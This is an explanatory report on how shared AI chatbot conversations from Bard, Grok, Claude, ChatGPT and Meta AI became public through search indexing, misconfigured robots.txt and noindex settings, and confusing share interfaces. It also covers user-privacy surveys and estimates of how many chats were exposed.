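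In October 2026 the website Windows Latest found an unlisted app, codenamed Project Pantheon, in Microsoft's online store. Microsoft had tested it as Context Vault. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, explains that the app lets people save web pages, files, screenshots, copied text, audio and video, then search the collection or ask questions about it. According to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*, the app takes no automatic screenshots, and people have to install it themselves.

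Saving only what the user chooses would remove much of what made Recall risky. A medical letter opened for ten seconds or a friend's disappearing message would not be saved by default. But people would have to know in advance what they will want later, and Recall's main attraction was that it let them find things they had not thought to keep.

Context Vault could also create new risks. Recall keeps its snapshots on the computer, but the tested version of Context Vault can use AI models in the cloud, so some of the saved material may leave the computer. Because it can use cloud models, it does not need the special chip in Copilot+ PCs and could run on many more machines. Huculak reports that it includes a connection through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI software to reach outside data. Other companies' tools, such as Claude and the programming assistant Cursor, could use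 this connection to read what the user has saved. A user who saved a contract to find it again might not expect a programming assistant to be able to read it.

Microsoft has considered encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app for Context Vault, but it has not confirmed any of them for a public version. It also has not announced a release or said that Context Vault will replace Recall.

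In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT on the Mac a feature called Computer History, which "looks a lot like" Recall according to Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*. In November the German report *Windows 11* (2026), on the site FinanzNachrichten, said that Microsoft apparently planned to offer Recall more widely after making some changes. If those changes leave AIXHost.exe as Hagenah found it, the same attack will work on more computers.

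## How did shared chatbot conversations get into search engines?

A share link leads to an ordinary web page, which search engines can list unless the site instructs them not to. Shared chats from Google's Bard and xAI's Grok had no such instruction. Anthropic used two instructions meant to keep Claude's shared chats out of search results, but when a journalist checked in July 2026, one prevented Google from reading the other.

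### From the Share button to a search result

Take the user who asked a chatbot to compare two heating systems and wanted a partner to see the answer. The conversation could reach strangers like this:

1. The user presses Share, and the service saves a copy of the conversation as it stands. On Claude, later messages stay private unless the user updates the copy, which leaves out any attached files.
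2. The service puts the copy on a page with a long random address. Anyone can open the page without an account.
3. The user sends the address to the partner, who posts it on a home improvement forum to get a second opinion.
4. A search engine's crawler reads the forum page, finds the address and fetches the chat.
5. The search engine indexes the chat. Somebody who searches for one of the boilers by name may now see it in the results.

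The user only pressed a button and sent a message. The partner's post let the crawler find the page, though the partner may have meant it only for a few people who know about boilers.

A crawler can also get addresses from the company. Many site owners publish a sitemap, a file that lists the pages they want search engines to visit. Anthropic says it does not give search engines a sitemap or directory of shared chats.

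### Why an unguessable address does not control access

*Good Practices for Capability URLs* (Tennison) gives developers advice from a technical group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards. It describes two ways to limit who reads a page. The server can ask each visitor for proof of permission, such as a password, or the site can put the page at an address that nobody could guess and give that address only to the intended readers.

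Attackers can't realistically find shared chats by guessing their addresses. Tennison recommends at least 120 random bits in the address, which allows about 1.3 × 10³⁶ combinations. Even if a service had a billion shared chats and an attacker tried a billion addresses a second, finding the first chat would take around 40 billion years on average.

But software copies addresses all the time, because nobody designed them to hold secrets. Browsers keep them in the history, and servers write them to logs in plain text. A page that loads an image or script from another company may send that company the page's address. Some browsers send visited addresses to their makers to check for fraudulent sites. If someone pastes an address with a stray space, the browser may treat it as a search query. Tennison warns that search engines can draw on any of these sources.

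Pulse Security's *Sensitive data in URLs* explains that some security products check the links people receive by submitting them to an online scanning service that keeps a public database. Depending on the settings, a private link can end up in that database even though nobody posted it, and office workers are unlikely to notice.

Advertising and analytics code can also send the addresses of conversations to outside companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of the 20 most popular chatbots, found that 17 included services from outside companies, and that many of those companies received identifiers for conversations. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* reports that Grok and Perplexity, an AI search service, sent the addresses of conversations to trackers such as Meta's. A tracker with the address of a public chat can open it. This is evidence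 that links reach more companies than users think, but neither finding shows that a tracker passed an address to a search engine, so they don't explain how chats appeared in search results.

Unguessable addresses still have advantages. The partner doesn't need an account, and can pass the link to a heating engineer without asking the user to add another reader. But the user cannot revoke just one person's access, so if the link reaches the wrong reader, the user has to turn it off for everyone.

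### What robots.txt and noindex each do

A site can give search engines two instructions about a page, and they control different things.

A website's robots.txt file lists addresses that crawlers should not fetch. A service that keeps its shared chats in a folder called "share" could add the line `Disallow: /share/`, but crawlers can ignore the file. The IETF's *RFC 9309*, the standard for robots.txt, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization".

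A noindex instruction tells search engines not to list a page. It can be a tag in the page's code or a line in the response headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, both have the same effect, and Google drops the page from its results even if other sites link to it. But Google has to fetch the page to find the instruction.

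The table shows the result of each combination in Google if the partner's forum post links to the chat with the words "our heat pump comparison".

| robots.txt block? | noindex? | What Google's crawler does | What can appear in results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Fetches the chat and reads it | The chat, which people can find by searching for words in it |
| Yes | No | Finds the address on the forum but does not fetch the chat | The address, perhaps with the forum's link text, but no description |
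| No | Yes | Fetches the chat and reads the noindex | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Finds the address on the forum but does not fetch the chat, so never reads the noindex | The address, exactly as with the block alone |

Using both looks safer than using one, so a careful engineer could easily make this mistake. Google's documentation warns against it, and Google's *Robots.txt Introduction and Guide* also tells site owners not to use robots.txt to hide pages from search results.

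A listing with only an address reveals less than one with an extract from the chat. Someone who searches for a phrase from the conversation probably won't find it, because Google has never read the text. But the block only stops crawlers, so anyone who clicks on the address sees the whole conversation. People can also find such addresses in bulk, without knowing what any of the chats are about, by using Google's "site:" operator, which limits a search to one website or one part of it.

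If Google has already listed a chat, a new robots.txt block does not remove it, and the block stops Google from seeing a noindex that the company adds later. Even without a block, Google may take months to revisit an unimportant page, so a company that wants the pages removed quickly has to ask Google to remove them.

One argument for blocking crawlers in robots.txt is privacy, because a noindex works only if the company lets Google's crawler read the conversation it wants to keep out of search. Some other crawlers ignore noindex or interpret it differently, and a block is at least a request not to copy the text. A site can get some of both benefits by writing separate robots.txt rules that let Google fetch the page and read the noindex but block other crawlers. Requiring readers to sign in works better than either instruction, but then anyone who receives the link needs an account.

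### Google Bard, September 2023

Google failed to keep shared conversations with its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, out of its own search results. Bard had offered share links for about a week when Gagan Ghotra noticed shared chats in the results and posted about it on X. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) found nothing in Bard's robots.txt to block them, and Willison (2023) wrote that the feature was not setting noindex correctly.

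Without either instruction, Google treated the chats like any other pages. It showed one as a featured snippet, an answer displayed above the ordinary results, to somebody who had asked why Google was slow to index their blog.

On 26 September, Danny Sullivan, who answered public questions for Google Search, wrote that Google did not intend the search engine to index shared chats and was working to block them. John Mueller, also of Google, wrote that the search staff would not help the Bard team, since the documentation on these controls was public. Google's policy is not to favour its own sites in search, so the Bard team had to follow the same instructions as everyone else.

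By the next day, Bard's robots.txt blocked crawlers from the shared chats. Glenn Gabe, who follows Google Search closely, pointed out that the chats' addresses could still appear in search results and said the team should also use Google's removal tool. On 28 September, Search Engine Roundtable found that the chats no longer appeared in the results.

That day Jack Krawczyk of the Bard team said that Google had removed the chats and blocked shared chats from being listed. He also said that Google had indexed only shared chats that were linked from blogs, forums or other public pages. This supports the explanation that the link in the forum post led to the search result. Google was in a good position to know, because it ran both the chatbot and the crawler, but the explanation also suited the company because it put part of the responsibility on whoever had posted the links.

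Other chatbots had the same problem as Bard. For *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) collected shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini in August 2025 that search engines had indexed and public web archives had preserved. The Gemini chats do not prove that Google's repair failed, because an archive can keep a page long after a search engine drops it.

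### Grok, August 2025

At the start of August 2025, OpenAI withdrew an option that let ChatGPT users make their shared chats discoverable in search. Later that month, Forbes reported that Google was also listing shared chats from Grok, a rival chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

The BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* confirmed through a Google search on 21 August that Grok chats appeared in the results. eWeek's *Grok AI’s Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google* (2025) reported that Bing and DuckDuckGo listed them too. As with Bard, the pages were open to everyone and had no noindex instruction, according to Digital Journal.

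Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, found that Grok's Share function also had no disclaimer that chats might become public. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had used it to show chats to colleagues and told Forbes he was surprised to find Google indexing them "despite no warnings of it".

Lambert's experience does not fit the forum example well, because he said he had shared the chats only with his team. A colleague might have posted a link, or software might have passed it on. Nolan offers another explanation, that Grok's website automatically published the links and left them open to search engines. If so, Google's crawler could have collected them from Grok's own site without help from any user. But Nolan does not identify a page that listed them, so how Google found the addresses remains uncertain.

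It is also unclear whether xAI fixed the problem. The company did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment, and MediaPost reported in August that search engines were still indexing the addresses of shared Grok chats. In September, MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* stated that OpenAI and xAI had both deleted their sharing features. This is wrong about OpenAI, which removed the search option but kept share links. It is also doubtful about xAI, because the IMDEA researchers later found Grok conversations that anyone with the link could open.

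### Claude, September 2025

A few weeks after the Grok reports, Forbes found shared Claude chats in Google and Bing. Anthropic said they appeared there because users had posted the links online. Its spokesperson Gabby Curtis told Forbes that the company did not give search engines a list of shared chats and was already blocking their crawlers from its site. According to MediaPost, Anthropic presented this as a difference from OpenAI and xAI.

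The chats have since disappeared from the results. Anthropic said it had blocked Google's crawler, but that would not necessarily have kept the chats out of search results. A block on crawling stops Google from reading a chat, but Google can still list its address if it finds a link elsewhere.

Google replied that publishers "have full control" over whether search engines index their pages. Publishers have that control if they use the right instruction, but Anthropic's statement suggests that it was relying on the wrong one.

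### Claude again, July 2026

On the weekend of 25 and 26 July 2026, members of a Reddit forum about Claude found that a "site:" search on Google brought up a long list of shared chats. 404 Media's *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* and other reports followed on 27 July.

The chats disappeared from Google within a day or so of the reports on Reddit, although accounts of the timing differ. *Think before you link*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites a BBC report that search engines lost access over the weekend. Horne notes that the technology site ZDNet still found some links on Monday morning, but that they seemed to have gone by the afternoon, so the removal may have happened in stages. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reported on Monday that many of the links themselves still worked.

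Anthropic again said that it did not give search engines a list of the links, and that they were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". It did not repeat its earlier claim about blocking crawlers, although the block was still in place.

The claim about guessing is correct, but the one about discovery is weaker than it sounds. Users choose to share a link, usually with a particular person. Anthropic treated that choice as making the content public, but the user may have had no part in what happened to the link afterwards.

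Google told Horne that many search engines had indexed the pages, and that it always respects a site owner's instructions on crawling and indexing. Under Google's rules, listing the bare address of a blocked page counts as respecting the block. So the two companies' statements were compatible, but users could not learn from either statement which instruction had failed.

### Was the noindex missing?

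The Decoder's early report, *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines*, stated that Claude's share feature "apparently lacked a noindex tag".

On 27 July Southern, a writer for Search Engine Journal, found that Claude's site sent each shared chat with a response header set to "none", which Google treats as noindex plus an instruction not to follow the page's links. Southern received the same header when posing as Google's crawler. But Claude's robots.txt prohibited all crawlers, including Google's, from fetching shared chats. Daniel J. Glover, an independent IT consultant, had reported the same conflict the day before.

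Both accounts could be right. Anthropic might have added the noindex header over the weekend, after people noticed the problem. Or the header might have been there for months, and the people who reported it missing may have looked for a tag in the page's code, where headers don't appear. Southern could not establish what Claude's site sent to Google when Google first found the addresses. Anthropic's September 2025 statement suggests that the block was old, but it gives no information about the header.

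A noindex instruction has no effect in Google if the site blocks Google's crawler from fetching the page. Anthropic therefore had to let the crawler fetch the pages, whether it had added the instruction that weekend or a year earlier.

The conflicting instructions also cannot explain why the chats disappeared so quickly. The block does not remove pages that Google has already listed, and Google could not read the noindex. Anthropic probably asked Google to remove the chats. Google told Horne that site owners can do this quickly. TechSpot likewise concluded that Anthropic seemed to have used Google's controls after the problem became public. Southern notes that, for more permanent removal, Google recommends a noindex that its crawler can read. With the settings Southern found on 27 July, Google could have listed another chat's address if a new link to it appeared on a public page.

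### Artifacts had a separate route

Claude can also make documents, small apps and charts, which Anthropic calls Artifacts. Users can publish each one at its own web address, in a different part of Claude's site from the shared chats. Removing the chats did not remove the Artifacts. On Monday afternoon, Axios reporters could no longer find conversations on Google but could still find Artifacts (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026). In August, a "site:" search by Mishcon de Reya still returned a list of them.

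Southern found that Claude's robots.txt did not mention the addresses used for Artifacts, so Google was free to fetch them. Southern did not check whether the pages had a noindex. The Decoder found that adding an ordinary search term to the "site:" search turned up many Artifacts, which suggests that Google had read at least some of them. Since Google kept listing them for weeks, it seems unlikely that all of them had a noindex that Google could read.

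Someone who builds a small game with Claude and publishes it may be pleased when strangers find it through search. But Axios also found business plans, diagrams of companies' computer systems and documents on how to conduct a clinical trial. Axios could not immediately verify who had made them or whether the information in them was genuine. A single rule for all Artifacts will not suit both the game's maker and the business plan's author. A separate option to appear in search, off by default, would let each of them decide.

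Southern points out that unsharing a chat does not unpublish an Artifact that Claude made in it, so people who want to withdraw both have to do so separately.

### What Anthropic and Google advise now

Anthropic now says on its help page about public links that it asks Google not to index shared chats, and that every shared chat page carries a noindex instruction. It also warns that some crawlers may ignore the instruction and that it cannot control where people post links.

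This is more useful to users than the July 2026 statements, but Anthropic does not mention robots.txt there. The noindex works in Google only if Anthropic has lifted the block that Southern found, at least for Google's crawler.

Anthropic also assures users that a privately sent link "won't land in search results on its own". This is probably true of most links, but security software can put a link from a private email into a public database, as Pulse Security describes, where a search engine could then find it. The assurance therefore doesn't cover links exposed by software that users do not know is running.

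If a chat does appear in search results, Anthropic tells the user to turn off the link and then use Google's tool for removing outdated content. Turning off the link matters more because it stops strangers from opening the chat, even while its address remains in the results. Southern had written in July that Claude users could not submit a removal request themselves, so Anthropic's advice adds an option missing from Southern's article.

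In October 2026, Google added advice on pages made for sharing to its spam guidance, telling site owners to use noindex or block crawling (Southern, 2026, *Google Adds Indexing Advice For Shareable Pages To Spam Guide*). Either may be enough to keep spam out of search results, since a blocked page gives Google no text to list. But Google's documentation makes clear that the two are not equivalent for private conversations. A company that followed the new advice by blocking crawling could still find its users' chats in a "site:" search.

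## Why did people publish conversations they meant to keep private?

Many users probably thought they were sending a conversation to a friend or saving it for themselves. In 2025, users of ChatGPT and the Meta AI app pressed buttons that made their chats public, and the buttons worked as designed. Both companies pointed out that users had chosen to share, but the dispute is over what users understood when they made that choice.

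### The ChatGPT checkbox

Someone who created a share link in ChatGPT in July 2025 saw a small window titled "Public link created". *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) shows a picture of it. The window had an empty checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the words "Allows it to be shown in web searches" beneath it. The link followed, with a button to copy it and icons for posting it to LinkedIn, Reddit or X.

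If the user left the box empty, anyone with the link could open the chat, but OpenAI did not intend it to appear in search results. Ticking the box allowed search engines to list the chat, so strangers could find it without the link. The copy button worked either way, so somebody who only wanted to send a chat to a partner had no reason to tick the box.

OpenAI introduced the option with little publicity. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills "short-lived experiment" where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) could not establish when it started, though Search Engine Journal says it was earlier in 2025.

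On 30 July, Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* revealed that thousands of shared chats were appearing in Google search results. People had written about addiction, physical abuse and mental illness. One had described their sex life, family history and unhappiness in a foreign country. ChatGPT did not show users' names, but some users had included enough detail for a reader to identify them.

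OpenAI first defended the labelling as "sufficiently clear", according to *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, an Ars Technica article that Holburn (2025) reposted. Fast Company published that defence on 31 July, and OpenAI dropped the option the same day.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called the feature "a short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations". In his statement, printed in full in Goodwin's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*, he stressed that users had opted in by picking a chat and then ticking a box, but conceded that the feature gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, objected to the experiment itself, telling Fast Company that technology companies "use the general population as guinea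 pigs".

Other people were baffled that anyone could misread the window. They had reason to be, since the title included the word "public", the explanation mentioned web searches, and the checkbox was unticked by default. Willison replied that the explanation makes sense only to someone who already knows that a page can be open to anyone and still be hard to find, that a site can decide whether Google lists it, and that "web searches" means Google and not the search box in their own ChatGPT history. He added that even a knowledgeable user might reject the correct reading, because hardly anyone would want a private chat to appear in Google.

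### Meta AI's Discover feed

Meta launched its AI app at the end of April 2025 with a public feed called Discover. In its announcement, *Introducing the Meta AI App*, Meta (2025) described the feed as a place to see how others used AI and to adapt their prompts. It promised that "nothing is shared to your feed unless you choose to post it".

To post a conversation, users tapped Share in the top right corner and then Post, a Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo for its article *PSA*. The conversation then went to the feed, which Willison found on the opening screen of the iPhone app.

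About a week after the launch, Fast Company's *Meta's AI social feed is a privacy disaster waiting to happen* found a spoken question about folic acid in which a woman gave her age and said she was past the menopause. The feed attracted much wider attention on 11 and 12 June, when the technology investor Justine Moore said that in an hour of browsing she had seen medical and tax records, home addresses, details of court cases and confessions of affairs. The BBC's report, carried in Graphic Online's *Meta AI searches made public*, described a user exploring whether to transition.

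Shared ChatGPT pages left out the user's name, but posts in Meta AI's Discover feed showed a username and profile picture. 404 Media's *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats* reports that almost all the chats were easy to connect to real people, because users signed in with their Facebook or Instagram accounts. A colleague who saw a user's medical question in the feed might therefore recognise who had asked it.

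Some posts showed clear signs that users didn't understand the feed was public. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* reported that one user added "keep this private" to posts that were already public. Another user tried to get a phone number deleted, and that exchange also ended up in the feed, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025).

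Meta replied that chats were private by default, that users could withdraw a post later, and that posting took several steps in order to create some friction. The company did not answer when Gizmodo asked why so many people seemed to have posted by mistake.

Meta was right that its AI feed contained only what users had shared, even if they had not understood what sharing meant. Gizmodo and Android Authority both describe the feed this way, but some critics misdescribed it. For example, CPO Magazine's *Meta AI Adds Warning That All Prompts, Including Those With Personal Information* stated that the feed could draw on any earlier conversation.

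### Mozilla's demands and Meta's changes

The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit organisation behind the Firefox browser, started a petition against the feed. Mozilla Foundation's *Meta*, the original version, made five demands, the first of which was to shut the feed down until Meta had real privacy protections in place. More than 10,000 people signed, and Meta got in touch. By 12 June the Mozilla Foundation had replaced its list with four demands that would let the feed continue:

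- show unmistakably when a prompt and its answer are about to become public;
- explain sharing more clearly, both at the moment of sharing and wherever shared posts appear;
- use familiar conventions, such as the standard menu that a phone opens when someone shares a photo;
- notify people who have already posted publicly, and explain how to delete those posts permanently.

Meta added a warning that "prompts you post are public and visible to everyone". The BBC quoted it on 13 June. A few days later, Engadget treated the warning as new and found that it seemed to appear only the first time someone shared. A user might see it when posting a picture of a dog, then post a medical question a month later without seeing it again. On 3 July, the Mozilla Foundation said that Meta had only "briefly" made a warning screen mandatory. Mozilla was still asking Meta to notify people who had already posted.

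The feed was also changing. Business Insider noticed fewer text conversations in June, according to Engadget, and CPO Magazine found mostly posts from Meta's own accounts. Willison recorded that by 3 August the sharing menu offered two choices. "Post to feed" came with an explanation that anyone could see the conversation, while "Share a link" was for sharing with "specific people". Willison thought this wording was excellent. The first option is hard to misread, but the second may suggest more privacy than it gives, because anyone who received a link could pass it on if Meta's links worked like ChatGPT's.

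Meta then replaced Discover with Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. Know Your Meme's *Meta's AI "Vibes" Feed* (2025) dates the launch to 25 September 2025, and Gánem's *Meta Launches Short-Form AI-Generated Video Feed* (2025) reported the planned replacement. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) presented the new feed as a source of creative inspiration and did not mention the accidental posts. People can still publish a video they later regret, but a video feed gives them much less reason to post a conversation about their health.

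### What people expect from a Share button

On a phone, tapping Share usually opens a menu of contacts and apps, where the user picks a person to send a photo or article to. People used to this are likely to expect the same from a chatbot, and Fast Company suggested that ChatGPT users were sending chats to close friends over WhatsApp. On Meta AI, however, tapping Share was the first step towards posting the chat publicly. Android Authority suggested that some users believed it saved the chat privately.

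People's experience with other chatbots would not have prepared them for a feed. Rachel Tobac, a security specialist quoted by Engadget, argued that people have an idea of how chatbots work and don't expect their questions to appear on something like social media.

OpenAI's help text encourages people to think of sharing as small-scale. A June 2026 version of the *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* says that links are for "friends, colleagues, and collaborators" and also recommends them as a way to return to a conversation later. Fast Company had suggested that some of the people whose conversations appeared in Google's results had created links for that purpose, so they may have been using the feature much as OpenAI recommends.

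The small print did little to correct these expectations. The only plain statement about search engines was in smaller, lighter text than the word "discoverable", which Willison calls insider jargon. Malwarebytes points out that many people tick every box they think they need to get what they want. Someone might have thought a chat had to be "discoverable" before a partner could open it. The link would then have worked for the partner, and neither would have had reason to suspect a mistake.

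The ChatGPT window in Willison's picture showed only the link, with no preview of the chat. A preview could have helped, because a link normally includes everything in the chat up to the moment of sharing. Someone who wanted to show a partner the last answer about heating costs might also have sent an earlier question about debts. OpenAI now tells users to review the whole preview before sending a link, and they can share a single answer instead.

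Seeing the text again would not have told users who could read it, though. To show them, ChatGPT could have previewed the chat as a Google result, and Meta AI could have previewed the post in the public feed with the user's name and picture above it.

### What surveys and experiments have found

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. They found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for emails or social media posts. Even so, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

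On average, the respondents also doubted that their conversations would stay private. But someone who suspects that a company's staff might read a chat could still be astonished to learn that a neighbour can find it on Google, so this doubt doesn't necessarily mean that people who confide in a chatbot have accepted the risk of exposure.

In the same survey, people's judgements of invented scenarios depended more on safeguards than on who received the conversations. The safeguards that helped were informed consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details. By these standards, Meta's feed was worse than ChatGPT's links because it attached an account to each post. Neither company had informed consent from users who misunderstood the button.

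Other surveys found that many people don't know who can see their conversations or how long companies keep them. In one by the search company DuckDuckGo, 53% of respondents did not know, or were unsure, that companies use conversations to train AI, and only 25% knew that a court or the police could demand them (PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*). The survey covered six practices, including human review of chats and differences in how companies store and delete them, and CyberInsider reports that 43% of respondents knew of none. DuckDuckGo markets its products on privacy and benefits if people distrust ordinary chatbots, so its figures should be treated with some caution.

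News coverage does not seem to be enough to make users aware of these risks. *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a marketing firm's survey published by Exploding Topics, found that three-quarters of respondents had seen at least some coverage of AI and privacy, but most were unaware of the specific publicised cases it asked about, including the Discover feed.

Smaller studies help explain the confusion. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), students were unsure where and for how long companies stored their chats, and what the chats were used for. About half the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) wanted to know who could see their conversations. One also wanted an independent check that companies deleted chats as promised.

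People who change one privacy setting can also wrongly assume that it protects them in other ways. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) observed people using a simulated version of ChatGPT with a tool for removing personal details. One participant turned off model training and memory, then stopped using the tool. This was only one person, but the mistake is easy to make. OpenAI explains on its help page that turning off training does not change who can open a shared link.

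Some evidence suggests that a chance to review a conversation helps. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested this with 188 people whom a chatbot interviewed. Afterwards, one group could edit what they had said, another could edit it with help from AI, and a third could not edit it. Those who could edit made small changes that removed private details but kept the substance of their answers. This suggests that people will use a review step if they get one, and that what they share afterwards is still useful. Participants knew they were being interviewed, though, so the result may not carry over fully to somebody who thinks they are texting a friend.

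### Is opting in enough?

Leaving the checkbox unticked by default did protect people who created a ChatGPT link and ignored the box. Far more chats would probably have reached Google if it had started out ticked.

But an opt-in shows what someone wants only if they understand it. The fewer people who want an option, the clearer its label has to be, because even a low error rate can produce more mistakes than deliberate choices. Suppose 10,000 people create links and only 50 want their chat in Google. If 1% of the other 9,950 tick the box by mistake, about 100 chats reach Google by accident and 50 on purpose. Two-thirds of the listed chats are then mistakes, even though 99% of the people who did not want to publish left the box alone.

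*OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reported that ChatGPT was also about to reach 700 million weekly users. If one in 100,000 of them made the mistake, that would be 7,000 people.

Meta's argument about friction has a similar weakness. Extra steps give people time to reconsider, but tapping Share and then Post can feel like the normal way to send something to friends. A third button would not have helped unless it made clear that strangers would see the chat.

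Some users published their chats knowingly, so a chat's presence in Google results or on Discover does not prove that its owner made a mistake. Fast Company found that many of the ChatGPT conversations contained no personal details. Researchers and reporters could see what people had published but usually not what they had intended, so the share published by mistake is unknown.

Public chats can also be useful. Someone who doesn't know what to ask a chatbot can learn from a stranger's successful prompt. Meta promoted Discover as a way to find new ideas, and Goodwin notes that chats in search results could help people find good prompts and answers. This is a good reason to let people publish, but publishing doesn't need to use the same button as sending a link to a friend. A separate Publish command with a preview of the public page would take someone posting a study guide a few extra seconds,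 and someone sending their partner a chat about debts would never need to open it.

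## How much was exposed, and what remained after removal?

Nobody knows how many conversations these features exposed against their owners' wishes. Published counts range from about 200 chats to more than 370,000, and they measure different things. Removing chats from Google made them harder to find but left more than 100,000 copies in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves web pages.

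### The counts

Some figures come from search engines. Dataconomy's *ChatGPT conversations are showing up in Google search* (2025) explains that Fast Company got its ChatGPT figure from a "site:" search on Google. For Grok, *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025) uses Google's estimate of the total. The 2025 figure for Claude, from *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* (Martin, 2025), is also Google's estimate. The 2026 figure comes from TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*.

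*Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025) described a set of chats that a researcher had scraped (downloaded in bulk with a program). Three more counts cover copies in the Internet Archive: Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* and julian-b.xyz's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025).

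| Service and date | Conversations | Basis of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | Nearly 4,500 | "site:" search on Google | Dataconomy |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | Nearly 100,000 | Scraped set of chats that Google had indexed | Cox |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 110,000 | Copies in the Internet Archive | Digital Digging |
| Several services, 2025 | More than 130,000 | Copies in the Internet Archive | 404 Media |
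| Six services, 2025 | 143,142 | Share links listed by the Internet Archive | julian-b.xyz |
| Grok, August 2025 | More than 370,000 | Google's estimate | Martin |
| Claude, September 2025 | Just under 600 | Google's estimate | Martin |
| Claude, July 2026 | At least 200 | Results on more than two dozen pages of a search | TechSpot |

### Why the counts are hard to compare

Google's totals are rough because it estimates them without counting every matching page. Two days after Martin reported Google's estimate for Grok, Nolan wrote that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 chats, but didn't say the figure was an estimate.

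*sharetrawl* (2026), a later research dataset of shared chats, draws on links found in web archives, public code and forums. By September 2026 it contained 80,297 Grok chats, about a fifth of Google's estimate. This doesn't prove that the estimate was too high, since many pages may have disappeared before they could be collected.

Searches can also miss many shared chats, because Google may not have indexed them all and a "site:" search may not return every page it has indexed. Digital Digging reported that OpenAI had removed nearly 50,000 ChatGPT conversations from Google's index, about eleven times as many as Fast Company's search had found. *Oups, vos discussions partagées sur Claude ont été indexées par Google* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that several hundred Claude chats had been indexed in 2026, but some forum users thought there were thousands.

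An archived chat may never have appeared in Google. According to the julian-b.xyz post, Google had never indexed several providers' chats, but the Internet Archive had saved links from all six services checked.

Archives and datasets also hold chats that predate ChatGPT's search option. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* (2025) compared old versions of OpenAI's help page. According to the 26 April 2025 version, search engines did not index shared links. According to the 28 April version, users could turn indexing on. The option therefore probably lasted about three months. *sharetrawl* includes 16,604 chats from 2023, so the size of such a collection does not show how many people turned indexing on.

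Adding the counts together would count some chats more than once, because the same chat can be in Google's search results, the Internet Archive and a scraped set.

They also include pages people meant to publish. Martin found marketers discussing how to create and share Grok chats so their businesses would rank higher in Google. The Claude chats that Google listed in 2025 included Anthropic's own prompts for apps and games.

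### What the chats contained

Reporters found some very sensitive pages. Cox's ChatGPT examples included discussions of confidential contracts and alleged texts of non-disclosure agreements. Martin found intimate medical questions and at least one password among the Grok chats. Cox (2026) reports in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* that some Claude chats that year contained home addresses and private keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

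The services also differed in what they exposed alongside the conversation. Grok's shared pages gave access to images, spreadsheets and some text documents that users had uploaded. Claude kept uploaded files private, but its replies sometimes quoted from them. The archived Claude chats that the julian-b.xyz author examined also listed each creator's full name.

These examples don't show how common such disclosures were, because reporters look for striking ones. Cox also found many requests for LinkedIn posts, and Digital Digging reported that most of the chats it found were harmless.

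Mollaeefar and colleagues tried to measure what share of 100,342 conversations contained private information. Of these, 87,035 came from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Copilot. The researchers kept only the users' messages. A program first substituted placeholders for details with a fixed format, such as email addresses. A language model running on the researchers' own computer then checked each chat for 44 types of private information and rated the risk.

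The model found private information in 8.1% of the chats. The rate was about 7% for ChatGPT and 10% for Gemini, but 37% for Copilot, which had by far the smallest sample. For every 10,000 chats, the model flagged roughly 350 disclosures of location, 150 names, 33 health details and 25 passwords or other access credentials. It rated three-quarters of the disclosures as low risk and 247, about one for every 400 chats, as critical. The critical ones included working credentials and health records that identified the patient.

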